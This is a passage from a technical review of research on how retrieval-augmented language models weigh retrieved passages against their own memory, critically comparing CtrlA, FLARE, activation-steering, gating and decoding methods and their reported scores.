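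| Dataset | FLARE | CtrlA without steering | CtrlA with honesty prompt | CtrlA with honesty steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 48.3% | 58.5% | 60.2% | 61.8% |
| ASQA | 29.9% | 36.8% | 36.8% | 37.0% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | no score on this model | 34.9% | 34.3% | 36.9% |

On PopQA, steering added 3.3 points of CtrlA's 13.5-point lead over FLARE, or about a quarter. On ASQA, it added 0.2 of 7.1 points, a difference that could come from about two of the 948 questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it added 2.0 points, which is small next to CtrlA's 20-point lead over FLARE on Llama2-7B-chat. Most of the lead must therefore come from other parts of the system or from differences in how the researchers set up the two methods.

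The honesty prompt raised the PopQA score about half as much as steering did, left the ASQA score unchanged, and slightly lowered the 2WikiMultihopQA score. Steering scored higher than the prompt on all three, but only by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The 1.6-point difference on PopQA is about 22 of its 1,399 questions, and the published tables have no margins of error. Steering had one clearer advantage on ASQA, where it raised the MAUVE score, a measure of how closely the replies resemble human writing, from 76.5 to 79.2, while the prompt lowered it to 71.5.

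The effect of steering also varied with its strength and the available documents. When CtrlA could search only Wikipedia, PopQA accuracy varied by about two points as the steering strength changed from 0 to 1.4. In a separate test on TriviaQA without retrieval, Liu and colleagues tried steering 45 combinations of layers, and accuracy ranged from roughly 50% to 55%. Since Mistral-7B scored 53.8% without retrieval in the main results, steering the wrong layers probably lowered accuracy.

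Several other components had larger effects than steering. Removing the check for refusals lowered accuracy from 44.1% to 38.0% on PopQA and from 70.8% to 68.3% on TriviaQA, again using only Wikipedia. We can't add the gains from the check and from steering, because they depend on each other. Steering makes the model refuse more often, and the check turns those refusals into searches. Some of the benefit credited to steering may therefore come from additional retrieval, and the check would trigger fewer searches in an unsteered model.

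The choice of search query affected results on ASQA. Searching with only the draft, after deleting its new and doubtful words, is close to FLARE's own method and scored 32.8%. Searching with the question and a query written to check the draft scored 37.0%.

The choice of retriever made an even bigger difference. With the same queries, CtrlA scored 37.0% on ASQA with BGE, a neural retriever, but only 28.5% with BM25. That 8.5-point gap is larger than CtrlA's lead over FLARE on this dataset.

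Nobody has tested CtrlA with FLARE's trigger in place of the confidence vector and everything else unchanged, so it is unclear how much the confidence reading contributes. At the thresholds Liu and colleagues tried on TriviaQA, CtrlA rarely skipped retrieval. Its retrieval frequency stayed between about 80% and 100%, and accuracy changed by at most about two points.

### Is the comparison fair?

Liu and colleagues ran their own version of FLARE for the first five datasets in the main table. They say they gave the single-search and fixed-schedule systems the same settings as CtrlA, but they don't say the same of FLARE. They describe FLARE's base model only as a 7B model, probably Mistral-7B, and don't specify the probability threshold or retriever. In the appendix, they say that matching conditions exactly across all the published methods was difficult and that they kept them as close as they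 could.

CtrlA's lead over FLARE on ASQA could depend on which retriever FLARE used in this comparison. If it used BM25, as the original FLARE did for Wikipedia, its 29.9% would be slightly ahead of the 28.5% that CtrlA scored with BM25. If it used BGE, CtrlA's lead stands.

A similar question on PopQA is whether FLARE could search the web, as CtrlA could. The 1,399 questions concern subjects with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month, and the 2018 copy of Wikipedia doesn't cover them all, so Liu and colleagues let CtrlA search the web as well. This raised its score from 44.1% to 61.8%. They report 48.3% for FLARE, which is higher than CtrlA's score without the web. The single-search system, which did share CtrlA's settings, scored 51.9%. It is very unlikely to have scored that high from Wikipedia alone, since CtrlA managed only 44.1% that way. FLARE's score suggests that it had web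 access too, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

A different problem with the TriviaQA result is that CtrlA's reported scores conflict. In the main results it scores 76.4%, four points above FLARE's 72.4%. In the appendix, the full system scores 70.8% using only Wikipedia, which would put it behind FLARE. Web search can't explain the gap, because Liu and colleagues say they didn't use it for TriviaQA in the main results either. Their chart of different thresholds also peaks at about 71%. They may have used a smaller sample for these extra tests, but they don't say so. The four-point lead is doubtful until someone explains the difference.

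For the multi-step questions, Liu and colleagues took FLARE's scores from Su and colleagues, who developed DRAGIN. Liu and colleagues' main table compares CtrlA on Mistral-7B with FLARE on Llama2-7B-chat. On 2WikiMultihopQA, CtrlA scored 36.9% and FLARE scored 14.3%. CtrlA scored 34.3% when Liu and colleagues also tested it on Llama2-7B-chat, so the difference in models explains only 2.6 points of the gap. Both teams used BM25 to search Wikipedia for these questions, so this is the best-matched part of the comparison.

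CtrlA also outscored FLARE with larger models. With Llama2-13B-chat, it scored 35.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA against 22.4% for FLARE, and with Vicuna-13B it scored 37.0% against 15.7%.

CtrlA searched more often, though. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it averaged 2.01 searches per question with Mistral-7B, compared with 0.94 for FLARE with Llama2-7B-chat. On HotpotQA, the averages were 3.28 and 1.07. Each question needs at least two facts, so a system that averages less than one search will often lack the evidence.

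The average of 0.94 also suggests that this version of FLARE differed slightly from the original. Jiang and colleagues' system begins every answer by searching with the user's question, so it would average at least one search per question. Either Su and colleagues' version skipped that first search on at least some questions, or they didn't count it. If their version skipped it, the original FLARE might do better on the same model.

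But more searching would not have closed the gap. With Llama2-7B-chat, searching at every sentence scored only 18.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA, despite 3.83 searches per question. On HotpotQA with Llama2-13B-chat, FLARE searched 3.38 times per question and scored 18.0%, compared with 22.3% without retrieval and 35.2% for CtrlA. Good timing and good queries evidently matter more than the number of searches.

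### Accuracy, honesty and source choice

None of these scores measures which source the model follows in a context-memory conflict. Suppose the correct answer is cholera, the passage supports it, and the model gives that answer. The model gets a point whether it remembered malaria and switched because of the passage or would have said cholera anyway. Liu and colleagues didn't sort the questions by whether Mistral-7B could answer them closed-book, and they didn't use counterfactual passages. The 3.3 points on PopQA could therefore come from following passages more closely, from refusing and then searching again, or from recalling more facts. A system could also gain accuracy on these datasets by always following its documents, if most of them were right.

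We also can't tell from Lou and colleagues' source-steering experiments whether steering is more accurate than FLARE. The conflicting passage was always in the prompt, so there was nothing for FLARE to look up, and we can't compare their percentages with FLARE's accuracy.

There is also limited evidence that the honesty vector makes models more honest. Liu and colleagues tested it without retrieval on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the 2024 version, they write that accuracy rises consistently with steering strength. The peer-reviewed version, *CTRLA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), corrects this to say that accuracy rises at first and then "declines rapidly", which Liu and colleagues attribute to damage to the model's representations. A higher score means the answers contain fewer misconceptions, but it doesn't show whether the model's statements match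 its beliefs, which a test like MASK would measure.

One of their examples suggests that the vector makes the model more ethical in general, not just more honest. When a user asks how to get away with breaking an antique, the unsteered model recommends denying all knowledge of it. With steering, it recommends repairing or replacing the antique and taking responsibility. Steering improved the advice here, which is separate from whether the model itself lies.

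Liu and colleagues tested the confidence vector on an easy task. They used 50 questions with no definite answer, such as philosophical ones, and 50 that a nursery-school child could answer, such as how many legs a cat has. The vector classified 42 of the first group and 47 of the second correctly. Active retrieval is harder because it has to distinguish facts a model can recall correctly from similar facts it can't. The vector also reacts to tone. It gave low scores to text with words like "possible" and "may", and to a description of someone acting nervously. A hesitantly worded passage might therefore trigger another search even if its facts are right. A false answer from memory might not trigger one if it is worded firmly, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

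### Newer models and replications

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication of CtrlA and no newer direct comparison of steering and FLARE, though some may exist. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) includes FLARE, DRAGIN and SeaKR among its baselines, but not CtrlA. CtrlA's own results come from models released in 2023, so they provide little evidence of how the two methods would compare on current systems.

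Recent work gives some reason to expect modest gains from steering. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tests steering in retrieval-augmented generation on 80 examples, half calling for a refusal and half containing a conflict. Adding a steering vector partly controlled the models' behaviour, but the gains varied across models, and steering the attention outputs was generally weaker than steering elsewhere. The paper compares steered models with unsteered ones, not with active retrieval, and 80 examples are too few to detect small differences.

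A complicated trigger also may not be worthwhile. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites an analysis of 35 active-retrieval methods in which simple uncertainty estimates often matched or beat complex pipelines. A confidence vector would need to beat the best of those simple estimates, which is probably not FLARE's rule.

*AntiPaSTO* (2026) applies honesty steering to a newer model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, using a similar pair of honest and dishonest personas. It reports separately how many answers steering flips in the intended direction, how many in the wrong direction, and how many it changes on unrelated control questions. CtrlA's accuracy figures give only the net result, so a gain of 3.3 points could hide many correct answers that steering made wrong.

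Liu and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could run a fairer test. They would need to test FLARE's trigger and CtrlA's, each with steering on and off, in the same system and on the same current model. All four versions should use the same retriever, documents, queries and refusal check, with thresholds that lead to about the same number of searches. The test should also include questions where the model's memory contradicts the retrieved passage, with the passage sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to show whether any gain in accuracy came from better use of the evidence.

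## When do steered models still favour memory?

When Lou and colleagues steered four models towards the passage on NQ-Swap, 35% to 45% of the replies still didn't give only the passage's answer. Not all of these failures are necessarily due to memory, since a reply can also mix the passage's answer with the remembered one or contain neither. Steered models seem most likely to keep giving the remembered answer when they have learned the fact well. Steering can also fail because a vector built on one kind of question may have little effect on another.

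### Three kinds of failure

Lou and colleagues print the model's replies for some of the failures. One question asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The correct answer is Ukraine, but the altered passage gives Kentucky. The researchers steered the model towards the passage at four strengths, and each time it still began its reply with Ukraine, the answer from memory. Without steering, the model even wrote that "the text states" this answer, although the researchers had removed it from the passage.

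At one of the four strengths, the model answered Ukraine and then said that the text was about Kentucky's borders. String matching classified this reply as "both", but a human reader would probably judge that the model had kept its remembered answer.

The reply that places the wreck of the Titanic in both Saint Petersburg and the North Atlantic does mix the context's answer with the remembered one. Steering harder didn't remove the remembered answer, and at the highest strength the reply became a garbled sentence about Saint Petersburg not being an ocean. The paper doesn't name the model that produced these failures. In a separate example, Gemma-2-9B switched completely to Saint Petersburg on the same question.

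In the last case, the question is which college the characters in *Gossip Girl* attend. The reference answers are New York University and Columbia, and the passage gives St Pancras International, a railway station. The model answered Yale without steering and Constance Billard, a school in the series, with steering. Both answers count as "neither" because they match neither the reference answers nor the passage. Yale may still have come from parametric memory, which can differ from the reference answers.

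The failures are less worrying because all three passages are absurd. A steered model may fail to name a railway station as a college because the passage is unconvincing, and the same steering strength might have worked with a plausible one.

The paper doesn't report how often each kind of failure follows steering towards the passage. It does give those counts for 100 replies from each of four other datasets, apparently from models steered towards memory. On ParaConflict, a set of coherent false passages, 34 replies contained both answers and every reply contained at least one. On MacNoise, one reply contained both and 17 contained neither. A low passage-only rate can therefore reflect replies with both answers on one dataset and replies with neither on another.

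### Facts the model knows well

Lou and colleagues also sorted the NQ-Swap questions by difficulty for Llama-3.1-8B. Without steering, the model gave only the remembered answer on 42.6% of easy questions and 12.4% of hard ones. Steering towards the passage raised passage-only answers from 45.8% to 56.2% on the easy questions and from 64.2% to 74.3% on the hard ones. The gain was about 10 points in both groups, so steering didn't close the gap between them. (All three difficulty groups score above the 55.5% in the main results, so the researchers must have used different questions or strengths here.)

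Adding evidence to the prompt raised the passage-only rate more than steering did. Increasing the contextual evidence from one unit to eight raised the unsteered model's rate from 49.4% to 73.5%. Steering added 6.1 points with one unit but only 1.3 with eight.

Firm memories can also override a short note that the system has stored for later use and placed in the prompt. In *TASK Memory*, Zhao and Wu (2026) gave five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters a note containing an updated fact, then asked about that fact. On questions where a model gave the old answer without the note, it repeated that answer 4.9% to 46.3% of the time with the note. The highest figure came from Llama-3.1-8B on CounterFact, where the "updates" are invented and the old answer is usually the true one. These models were unsteered, but their errors are the kind that steering towards the prompt should fix.

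### The same vector on other questions

A vector is much more useful if developers don't have to rebuild it for every task. Lou and colleagues used NQ-Swap to build a vector for each model and choose its strength, then applied it to four other datasets. The table shows how often the models gave only the passage's answer before and after steering towards the passage. In MemoTrap, the passage is an instruction to end a familiar saying with an unexpected word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy".

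| Model | MacNoise | ParaConflict | CounterFact | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0% → 34.1% | 81.4% → 90.8% | 60.0% → 60.7% | 30.0% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.6% → 33.7% | 95.8% → 96.5% | 67.1% → 72.7% | 5.3% → 13.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% → 43.0% | 70.4% → 92.8% | 48.1% → 73.3% | 16.2% → 20.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% → 45.0% | 92.9% → 94.7% | 65.2% → 71.9% | 27.5% → 48.4% |

Steering raised every rate, but Llama hardly moved on CounterFact and gained 23 points on MemoTrap, while Gemma gained 25 points on CounterFact and only 4 on MemoTrap. The difficulty of steering therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset. Qwen was still the most likely to complete familiar sayings in the usual way. It had done so for 83.8% of them before steering, so most of its remaining failures on MemoTrap probably come from memory.

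Some of these gains may be smaller than they look, because steering reduced the number of valid replies from Llama. An appendix lists the counts of valid replies at each steering strength, and the last column below multiplies the rates by those counts.

| Dataset | Valid replies | Passage's answer, as a share of valid replies | Passage's answer, approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacNoise | 1,047 → 706 | 27.3% → 43.8% | 286 → 309 |
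| ParaConflict | 1,711 → 1,292 | 81.8% → 98.8% | 1,400 → 1,276 |
| CounterFact | 2,160 → 2,005 | 60.8% → 63.0% | 1,313 → 1,263 |
| MemoTrap | 624 → 571 | 30.1% → 58.0% | 188 → 331 |

If the missing replies are counted as failures, steering produced many more passage answers only on MemoTrap, and it produced fewer on ParaConflict and CounterFact. The paper doesn't explain what makes a reply invalid. The steered rates also differ from those in the main results, although the text describes both as transfer from NQ-Swap. On MacNoise, the next strength up left only 147 valid replies, of which 21.1% gave the passage's answer, although the appendix is meant to show that the effect is stable at neighbouring strengths.

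### Retrieved documents, false and real

Lou and colleagues also tested the NQ-Swap vector on two retrieval benchmarks. Llama's score rose from 62.0 to 82.0 on RGB but only from 23.7 to 25.8 on CRAG. The other three models gained 5 to 17 points on RGB and 1 to 2.5 on CRAG.

The RGB gain is an increase in false answers. The test has 100 questions, each with up to three passages supporting a false answer, and a reply scores a point when it gives that answer. In the paper's examples, the steered model names Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as the winner of the 2020 US presidential election, and Germany instead of France as the winner of the 2018 World Cup. Llama's extra 20 points therefore mean about 20 more false answers. A developer who wants a model to follow documents strictly might welcome that, but it would be wrong to report it as better question answering.

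CRAG uses passages from real web searches, which can be long, out of date or only partly relevant, and it scores replies against the correct answer. Llama's improvement is about ten questions in a sample of 500. Roughly three-quarters of its replies still failed, and we can't attribute all of those failures to memory. Steering towards the prompt doesn't identify which part of it to use, so the model may have missed the relevant passage. It may also have misread the passage or reasoned badly from it, and Lou and colleagues accept that the scores can't separate these causes.

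The meaning of the steering sign is also unclear. The paper defines a positive strength as a push towards memory, yet all its RGB and CRAG examples use positive strengths. The researchers may have reversed the sign for these tasks without saying so. If they didn't, pushing the model towards memory made it repeat the passages, which would cast doubt on what the vector represents.

### Code with a withdrawn function

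Most experiments on steering models between evidence and memory use short factual answers. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, also tested programming. They had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters write Python code, then told each model that a function it had used no longer existed. Using the function again counted as relying on memory. For comparison, they also gave the models false statements about capitals and Olympic gold medallists.

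Their vector also starts from a difference of means, between prompts with and without a conflict. They keep only the part along the direction of a probe trained to detect which source the model is using. The table shows how often steering towards the prompt succeeded among replies that hadn't already followed the prompt.

| Task | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2.4% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
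| Olympic winners | no replies to change | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Code, HumanEval+ problems | 16.3% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Code, MBPP+ problems | 23.9% | 6.0% | 5.7% |

The 8B model's results fit the idea that strong memories are harder to override by steering. Given a plain false statement without steering, it followed the prompt 0.5% of the time on capitals and 77% on Olympic winners. Steering changed 1% of the remaining replies about capitals and 24% of those about winners. The 3B model's results don't fit, because it also favoured memory on capitals but switched slightly more often there than on winners. On code, both larger models were easier to steer towards memory than towards the prompt. Bae and colleagues suggest that common Python functions, like capitals, appear so often in training data that the models have memorised them very strongly.

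Each test used only 100 conflict prompts, and some rates were calculated from far fewer. Steering the 8B model towards memory on capitals succeeded 20% of the time, but the model already relied on memory in nearly every case, so the 20% may be one reply out of five. According to the abstract, steering improves on a random baseline by up to 12.6%. In the results, however, 12.6% is the success rate of a vector learned on questions and applied to code in the 8B model, with no baseline for comparison.

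The scoring favours steering in one respect, because a reply counts as following the prompt if it leaves out the withdrawn function, whether or not the code works. When the prompt also offered a replacement function, the unsteered 8B model often gave the programming equivalent of a mixed answer, using the old and new functions together.

### Readable, steerable or used

Researchers often treat a successful steering vector as evidence that they have found what the model uses to choose a source. That doesn't follow. Suppose an activation has three numbers, (a, b, c), and the later layers favour the prompt's answer according to the score a + 4c. Prompts that present a claim with high authority give (2, 3, 0), and prompts that present it with low authority give (1, 0, 0). (These values are invented.)

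A probe can read the authority perfectly from b, but b has no effect on the score. Adding 1 to c raises the score by 4, so c would work well as a steering vector. But c is 0 in every ordinary prompt, so only a causes the unedited model to respond to authority. We can identify a by swapping each number between the two kinds of prompt and seeing which swap changes the score.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, ran this test on real models. Their prompts made a false claim about a familiar object's colour and varied only how the claim was presented. A high-authority prompt might read, "The grass is definitely purple," while a low-authority one presented the claim as an unverified rumour. The model then chose among 12 colours. They also varied the credibility of the source, the cited evidence and the degree of consensus. Changing "I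 might be wrong" to "I am certain" shifted Qwen2.5-7B's context-following rate by only about one point.

They built the authority direction from prompts in which the claim was true, so the direction couldn't simply encode a conflict. At each layer,

d = mean activation with high authority − mean activation with low authority.

Ordinary steering with this vector, d, strongly affected how often Qwen2.5-7B followed the context. Adding 4d to low-authority prompts raised the rate from 14% to 76%, and subtracting 3d from high-authority prompts cut it from 90% to 6%. But these are large interventions, and they don't show what happens without them.

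For the exchange, let s be d scaled to length 1, and let z = s · h be an activation's position along it. The researchers took two prompts with the same false claim but different authority, and gave one the other's position:

h' = h + (z from the other prompt − z)s.

Everything at right angles to s stayed as it was. They repeated this at eight layers and in both directions, then calculated

gap closed = (rise in low-authority prompts + fall in high-authority prompts) / (high-authority rate − low-authority rate),

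where every term refers to the context-following rate. The exchange closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Exchanging positions along random directions closed almost none of it.

The abstract overstates this result by describing it as reproducing 30% to 68% of the authority effect. The formula adds the changes in both prompts' rates, so a perfect exchange, in which each prompt took on the other's rate, would score 200%. On average, each exchange reproduced about half the stated share, or 15% to 34% of the effect, which Shih and colleagues also report as a "mediation index". The result still supports their main claim that the unedited models use something along this direction, but most of the authority effect must arise in other ways. The evidence is also weaker outside Qwen. Compared with one demanding set of control directions, this direction's effect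 was only 1.2 times as large in Llama and barely distinguishable in OLMo.

Adding more directions changed Qwen's answers further, but the extra directions weren't specific to authority. On colour facts that Shih and colleagues had held out, exchanging positions along one direction reproduced 33% of the effect per exchange, and along four reproduced 84%. When they rebuilt the directions with the authority labels shuffled, sets of four did at least as well in 66 of 99 attempts, and sets of two did in all 99.

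### A borrowed direction and borrowed values

Shih and colleagues then asked whether a direction learned on one task works on another. They wrote similar prompts about what objects are made of and tested Qwen2.5-7B again. On the materials prompts, the direction learned on materials closed 57% of the gap, while the one learned on colours closed 9%. On the colour prompts, the direction learned on colours closed 74% and the one learned on materials closed 21%.

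In all of those tests, the exchanged positions came from the task being tested. The researchers also kept the direction learned on materials but took the positions from colour prompts. This closed 68% of the gap, compared with 8% when they scrambled which positions came from high-authority prompts. The average position for high or low authority worked about as well as one from an individual prompt. Apparently little more than "high" or "low" carried over, and it had an effect only along a direction suited to the new task.

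Finally, they took an authority direction learned on facts about states and tested it on facts about countries, and the reverse. A random high-authority prompt had at least a 99.5% chance of scoring above a random low-authority one along the borrowed direction. But like b in the invented example, the position had little effect. Exchanging positions changed the answers by at most 1.4 points in one test and 3.8 in the other, although authority itself changed the context-following rate by 45 to 49 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they exchanged positions at one layer at a time instead of eight, and single-layer exchanges had smaller effects on colours too.

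The weak transfer seems to contradict Lou and colleagues' finding that a borrowed vector worked on MacNoise about as well as one learned there, and better in Mistral (45.0% against 31.1%). The results may differ because an exchange moves an activation only as far as two ordinary prompts differ, whereas steering can move it as far as needed. A borrowed direction that is only partly correct might be enough to steer the model, even if it plays little part in the model's normal choice. Nobody has run the exchange test on the vector from Lou and colleagues. Minder and colleagues trained their knob by exchanging positions between runs, so it passes a version of this test for written instructions.

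### Predicting which vectors will work

Some vectors are weak even on the task that produced them. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that steering works better when the two sets of activations behind a vector are far apart compared with the spread inside each set. They measure this as

separation = |v|² / (spread of set A + spread of set B),

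where v is the steering vector, and the spread is the variance summed over all the numbers in the activation.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, set A was (3, 1) and (5, 3), set B was (1, 3) and (1, 5), and v was (3, −2), so |v|² is 13. The spreads, measured as average squared distances from each mean, are 2 and 1. Dividing |v|² by their sum gives a separation of about 4.3. If every point were three times as far from its own mean, v would be the same, but the separation would drop to about 0.5. With that much scatter, an average over a limited number of prompts is more likely to include something irrelevant.

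Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as how fast the preference for the desired answer grew with steering strength. Its correlation with separation was 0.76, or 0.74 after they allowed for differences between datasets. In artificial data where they knew the true direction, separation also closely tracked how well the vector matched that direction.

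These correlations come from multiple-choice tests, and none of the datasets contained a conflict between a passage and memory. The measure would still be easy to try. Lou and colleagues choose their layer by the angle between the two means, which doesn't account for the scatter within each set. A large scatter on some tasks might explain part of their uneven results, but they don't report the scatter.

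### A vector in place of the passage

Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested whether a vector can store a passage's fact so that the text can be left out. Using Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, he recorded how a sentence such as "My dog's name is Pepper" changed the activations in a few late layers, averaged the change, and added it back in a later conversation on the same subject.

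The steered models used the fact properly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96% to 98% when the sentence was in the prompt. Stronger steering mostly produced loops such as "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The vector also didn't help the models answer yes-or-no questions about the facts. When Jumle decoded the vector layer by layer, the word "Pepper" ranked near the top of the vocabulary only in about the last sixth of the network.

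His explanation is that attention normally returns to the sentence and extracts what each new question requires, whereas a stored vector is a fixed average over a few earlier prompts. That average can encode a word to output, but not how to use it. This is an interpretation, but it fits a result from Zhao and Wu. With their steering vectors but without the accompanying note, the model answered only 1.7% of CounterFact questions, slightly below the rate with no memory at all.

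Broad preferences survived better than facts, but their meaning depended on what Jumle subtracted. When he subtracted the activations for "I'm a huge jazz fan" from those for "I can't stand jazz music", the models steered away from jazz. When he instead subtracted an average of similar dislikes, such as rock and classical music, the 9B model recommended Miles Davis, because the subtraction had removed the shared idea of dislike and left only jazz. Source vectors built from prompts with and without a passage carry a similar risk.

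### The cost when nothing conflicts

In ordinary use, most questions involve no conflict between a passage and the model's memory, and a constant steering vector can still reduce accuracy on them. Lou and colleagues tested their vector on questions without a conflicting passage, using only those that the model, probably Llama-3.1-8B, had answered correctly. Steering towards the passage cut accuracy from 100% to 85.5% on ParaConflict, 86.7% on MacNoise, 91.1% on MemoTrap and 91.7% on CounterFact.

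Steering towards memory should have been harmless here, since the remembered answers were all correct. It was nearly harmless on ParaConflict, where accuracy was 98.0%. On the other three datasets, it lowered accuracy more than steering towards the passage did, and accuracy on MacNoise fell to 80.8%. The vector must therefore disturb something besides the model's choice of source.

Constantly steering a model towards its prompt can also make it use text that doesn't apply to the question. Zhao and Wu put a stored note about one person or thing in Qwen3-8B's prompt, then asked the same kind of question about another. On CounterFact, the model wrongly repeated the note's answer 39.2% of the time without steering and 43.5% with a vector that always favoured the note. On reworded questions where the note did apply, the model used it 88.2% of the time with or without that vector. Switching between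 two vectors according to whether the note was relevant raised correct use to 96.7% and reduced misuse to 7.5%.

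## Can a system learn which source to trust in each case?

A fixed steering vector shifts the model in the same direction whether the retrieved passage is right or wrong, so steering towards passages makes the model accept false ones, and steering towards memory makes it ignore corrections. Several newer methods adjust the steering for each case. They can outperform a fixed vector only if there is some signal of which source is wrong, and most use the model's confidence.

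### When each fixed push wins

Suppose steering works perfectly, and each question comes with one passage that states either the correct answer or a false one. A correct reply scores 1.

| Passage | Memory | Steered to the passage | Steered to memory | Ideal selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False | Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| False | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

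Over many questions, a model steered to follow the passage scores p, the share of passages that are accurate, and one steered to rely on memory scores m, its closed-book accuracy. Following the passage is therefore the better fixed policy when p > m. If 80% of passages are accurate, 60% of closed-book answers are correct and the two are independent, the fixed policies score 80% and 60%, while an ideal selector, which picks a correct source whenever there is one, scores 92%.

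The break-even point varies a lot between models and subjects. In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B 19,277 questions from six datasets without any passage, and it got 61% right. Steering that always made the model follow the passage would therefore beat steering that always made it rely on memory only if more than 61% of the passages were accurate. The break-even point is 20% for the news questions in NewsQA and 81% for the quiz questions in SearchQA. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it is 48% overall.

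A moderate steering strength doesn't solve the problem. If a model follows its passage on a share f of questions, regardless of which source is right, then

accuracy = f × p + (1 − f) × m,

which always lies between p and m. To do better than both, the system has to follow the passage more often when it is true than when it is false.

### A gate trained on both kinds of conflict

*SHIFT* (June 2026) presents a small trained gate for this purpose. Li and colleagues later renamed the method SPARK, and the scores below come from their revised paper.

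SHIFT leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a gate to every feed-forward block. For each token, the gate reads the activation h that enters the block and computes

g = 2 × σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are learned and σ squeezes its input between 0 and 1. The system then multiplies the block's output by g. If w · h + b is 0, g is 1 and nothing changes. If it is −1.1, g is about 0.5 and the block contributes half as much. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gates have about 131,000 parameters in total, or 0.0016% of the model's. The design assumes that feed-forward blocks are a good place to turn memory up or down, which the studies of attention heads give some reason to doubt.

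To build the training set, Li and colleagues asked the model each question five times without a passage and kept the questions on which at least three answers agreed. If the majority answer was wrong, they supplied a passage that supported the correct one. If it was right, they supplied a related passage that didn't contain the answer. Each kind of example made up about half the set. The model wrote four replies to each example, and reinforcement learning adjusted the gates to favour the replies with the highest rewards. A reply earned up to one point for its format and another for matching the correct answer. Li and colleagues call the second part a faithfulness reward, but it rewards accuracy, because the correct answer sometimes comes from memory rather than the passage.

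The main test uses MRQA, a collection of six question-answering datasets. The scores are average F1, which measures how closely a reply's words match the reference answer.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 10.8 | 31.0 |
| Passage, unmodified model | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| CtrlA | 24.7 | 55.0 |
| CoRect | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| CK-PLUG | 63.1 | 69.5 |
| Knowledgeable-R1, trained to resist misleading passages | 62.1 | 75.4 |
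| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.5 | 75.2 |
| SHIFT (revised version) | 67.0 | 75.9 |

SHIFT has the best average on both models, but on the larger one it is less than a point above the unmodified model. The paper claims a lead of up to 3.49%, which refers to one dataset, HotpotQA, with the smaller model. SHIFT's average lead over the next-best result is 1.4 points on the smaller model and 0.6 on the larger.

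Much of the smaller model's gain came from learning the answer format. On three of the datasets, the unmodified model averaged 59.9. Gates trained only on the format reward raised this to 65.2, and the full method raised it to 69.1. A version whose gates couldn't respond to the input, and so applied the same steering every time, reached only 60.2.

MRQA's passages contain the correct answer, so a model that always followed them would do well. Breaking down the results by which source is wrong is a better test of whether a model can choose the right one. These figures for Qwen3-8B are averages over the six datasets.

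| Case | Unmodified | Knowledgeable-R1 | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources right | 84.8 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| Memory right, passage wrong | 40.5 | 41.3 | 52.0 |
| Memory wrong, passage right | 66.1 | 66.0 | 66.1 |

SHIFT gains more than 11 points when the passage is wrong and loses nothing when it is right. This looks like real selection, but the gate may simply be detecting whether the passage answers the question. Most of the "wrong" passages don't state a false answer. They are real passages about something slightly different. For example, one question asks which club based at Old Trafford Joe Ford played for, and the passage describes another footballer, Peter Ford. The model with gates correctly answers Manchester United, but the passage offered no competing answer.

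ConFiQA's passages state false answers, and the gates made Qwen3-8B follow them more often. The context-following rate rose from 27.2% to 28.6% on single-step questions, from 21.3% to 30.3% on multi-step questions with one false fact, and from 18.5% to 21.1% on those with several false facts. Li and colleagues count this as an improvement because the benchmark rewards following the passage, but it is a bad sign for a system meant to protect correct memories from bad documents.

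The gates carry some information about which source is right. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the gate values of Qwen3-8B, and it separated the two kinds of conflict with a score of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That result also depends on the off-topic passages.

### Two rules based on the model's probabilities

CK-PLUG and AdaCAD need no training. At each token, they compute the model's probabilities with and without the passage and compare the two.

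CK-PLUG, which Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Parameters vs. Context*, looks at how the passage changes the entropy H, which is low when the model is confident:

confidence gain = H(without passage) − H(with passage).

If the gain is zero or positive, CK-PLUG changes nothing. If it is negative, the passage has made the model less sure, and CK-PLUG treats the token as a conflict. It then scores each likely token by

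w × log p(without) + (1 − w) × log [p(with) / p(without)].

A user can set w by hand, with 1 favouring memory and 0 favouring the passage. In Llama3-8B, on Natural Questions with false passages, this moved the memorisation ratio between 9.9% and 71.9%, against 43.5% for the unmodified model. When the change was not restricted to flagged tokens, the share of replies containing either source's answer fell from 82.4% to 53.8% at w = 0.

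In automatic mode, CK-PLUG chooses the weight itself:

w = H(with) / [H(with) + H(without)].

AdaCAD, from Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), is a version of context-aware decoding that sets its own strength. It measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence D, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The score for each token is

log p(with) + D × log [p(with) / p(without)].

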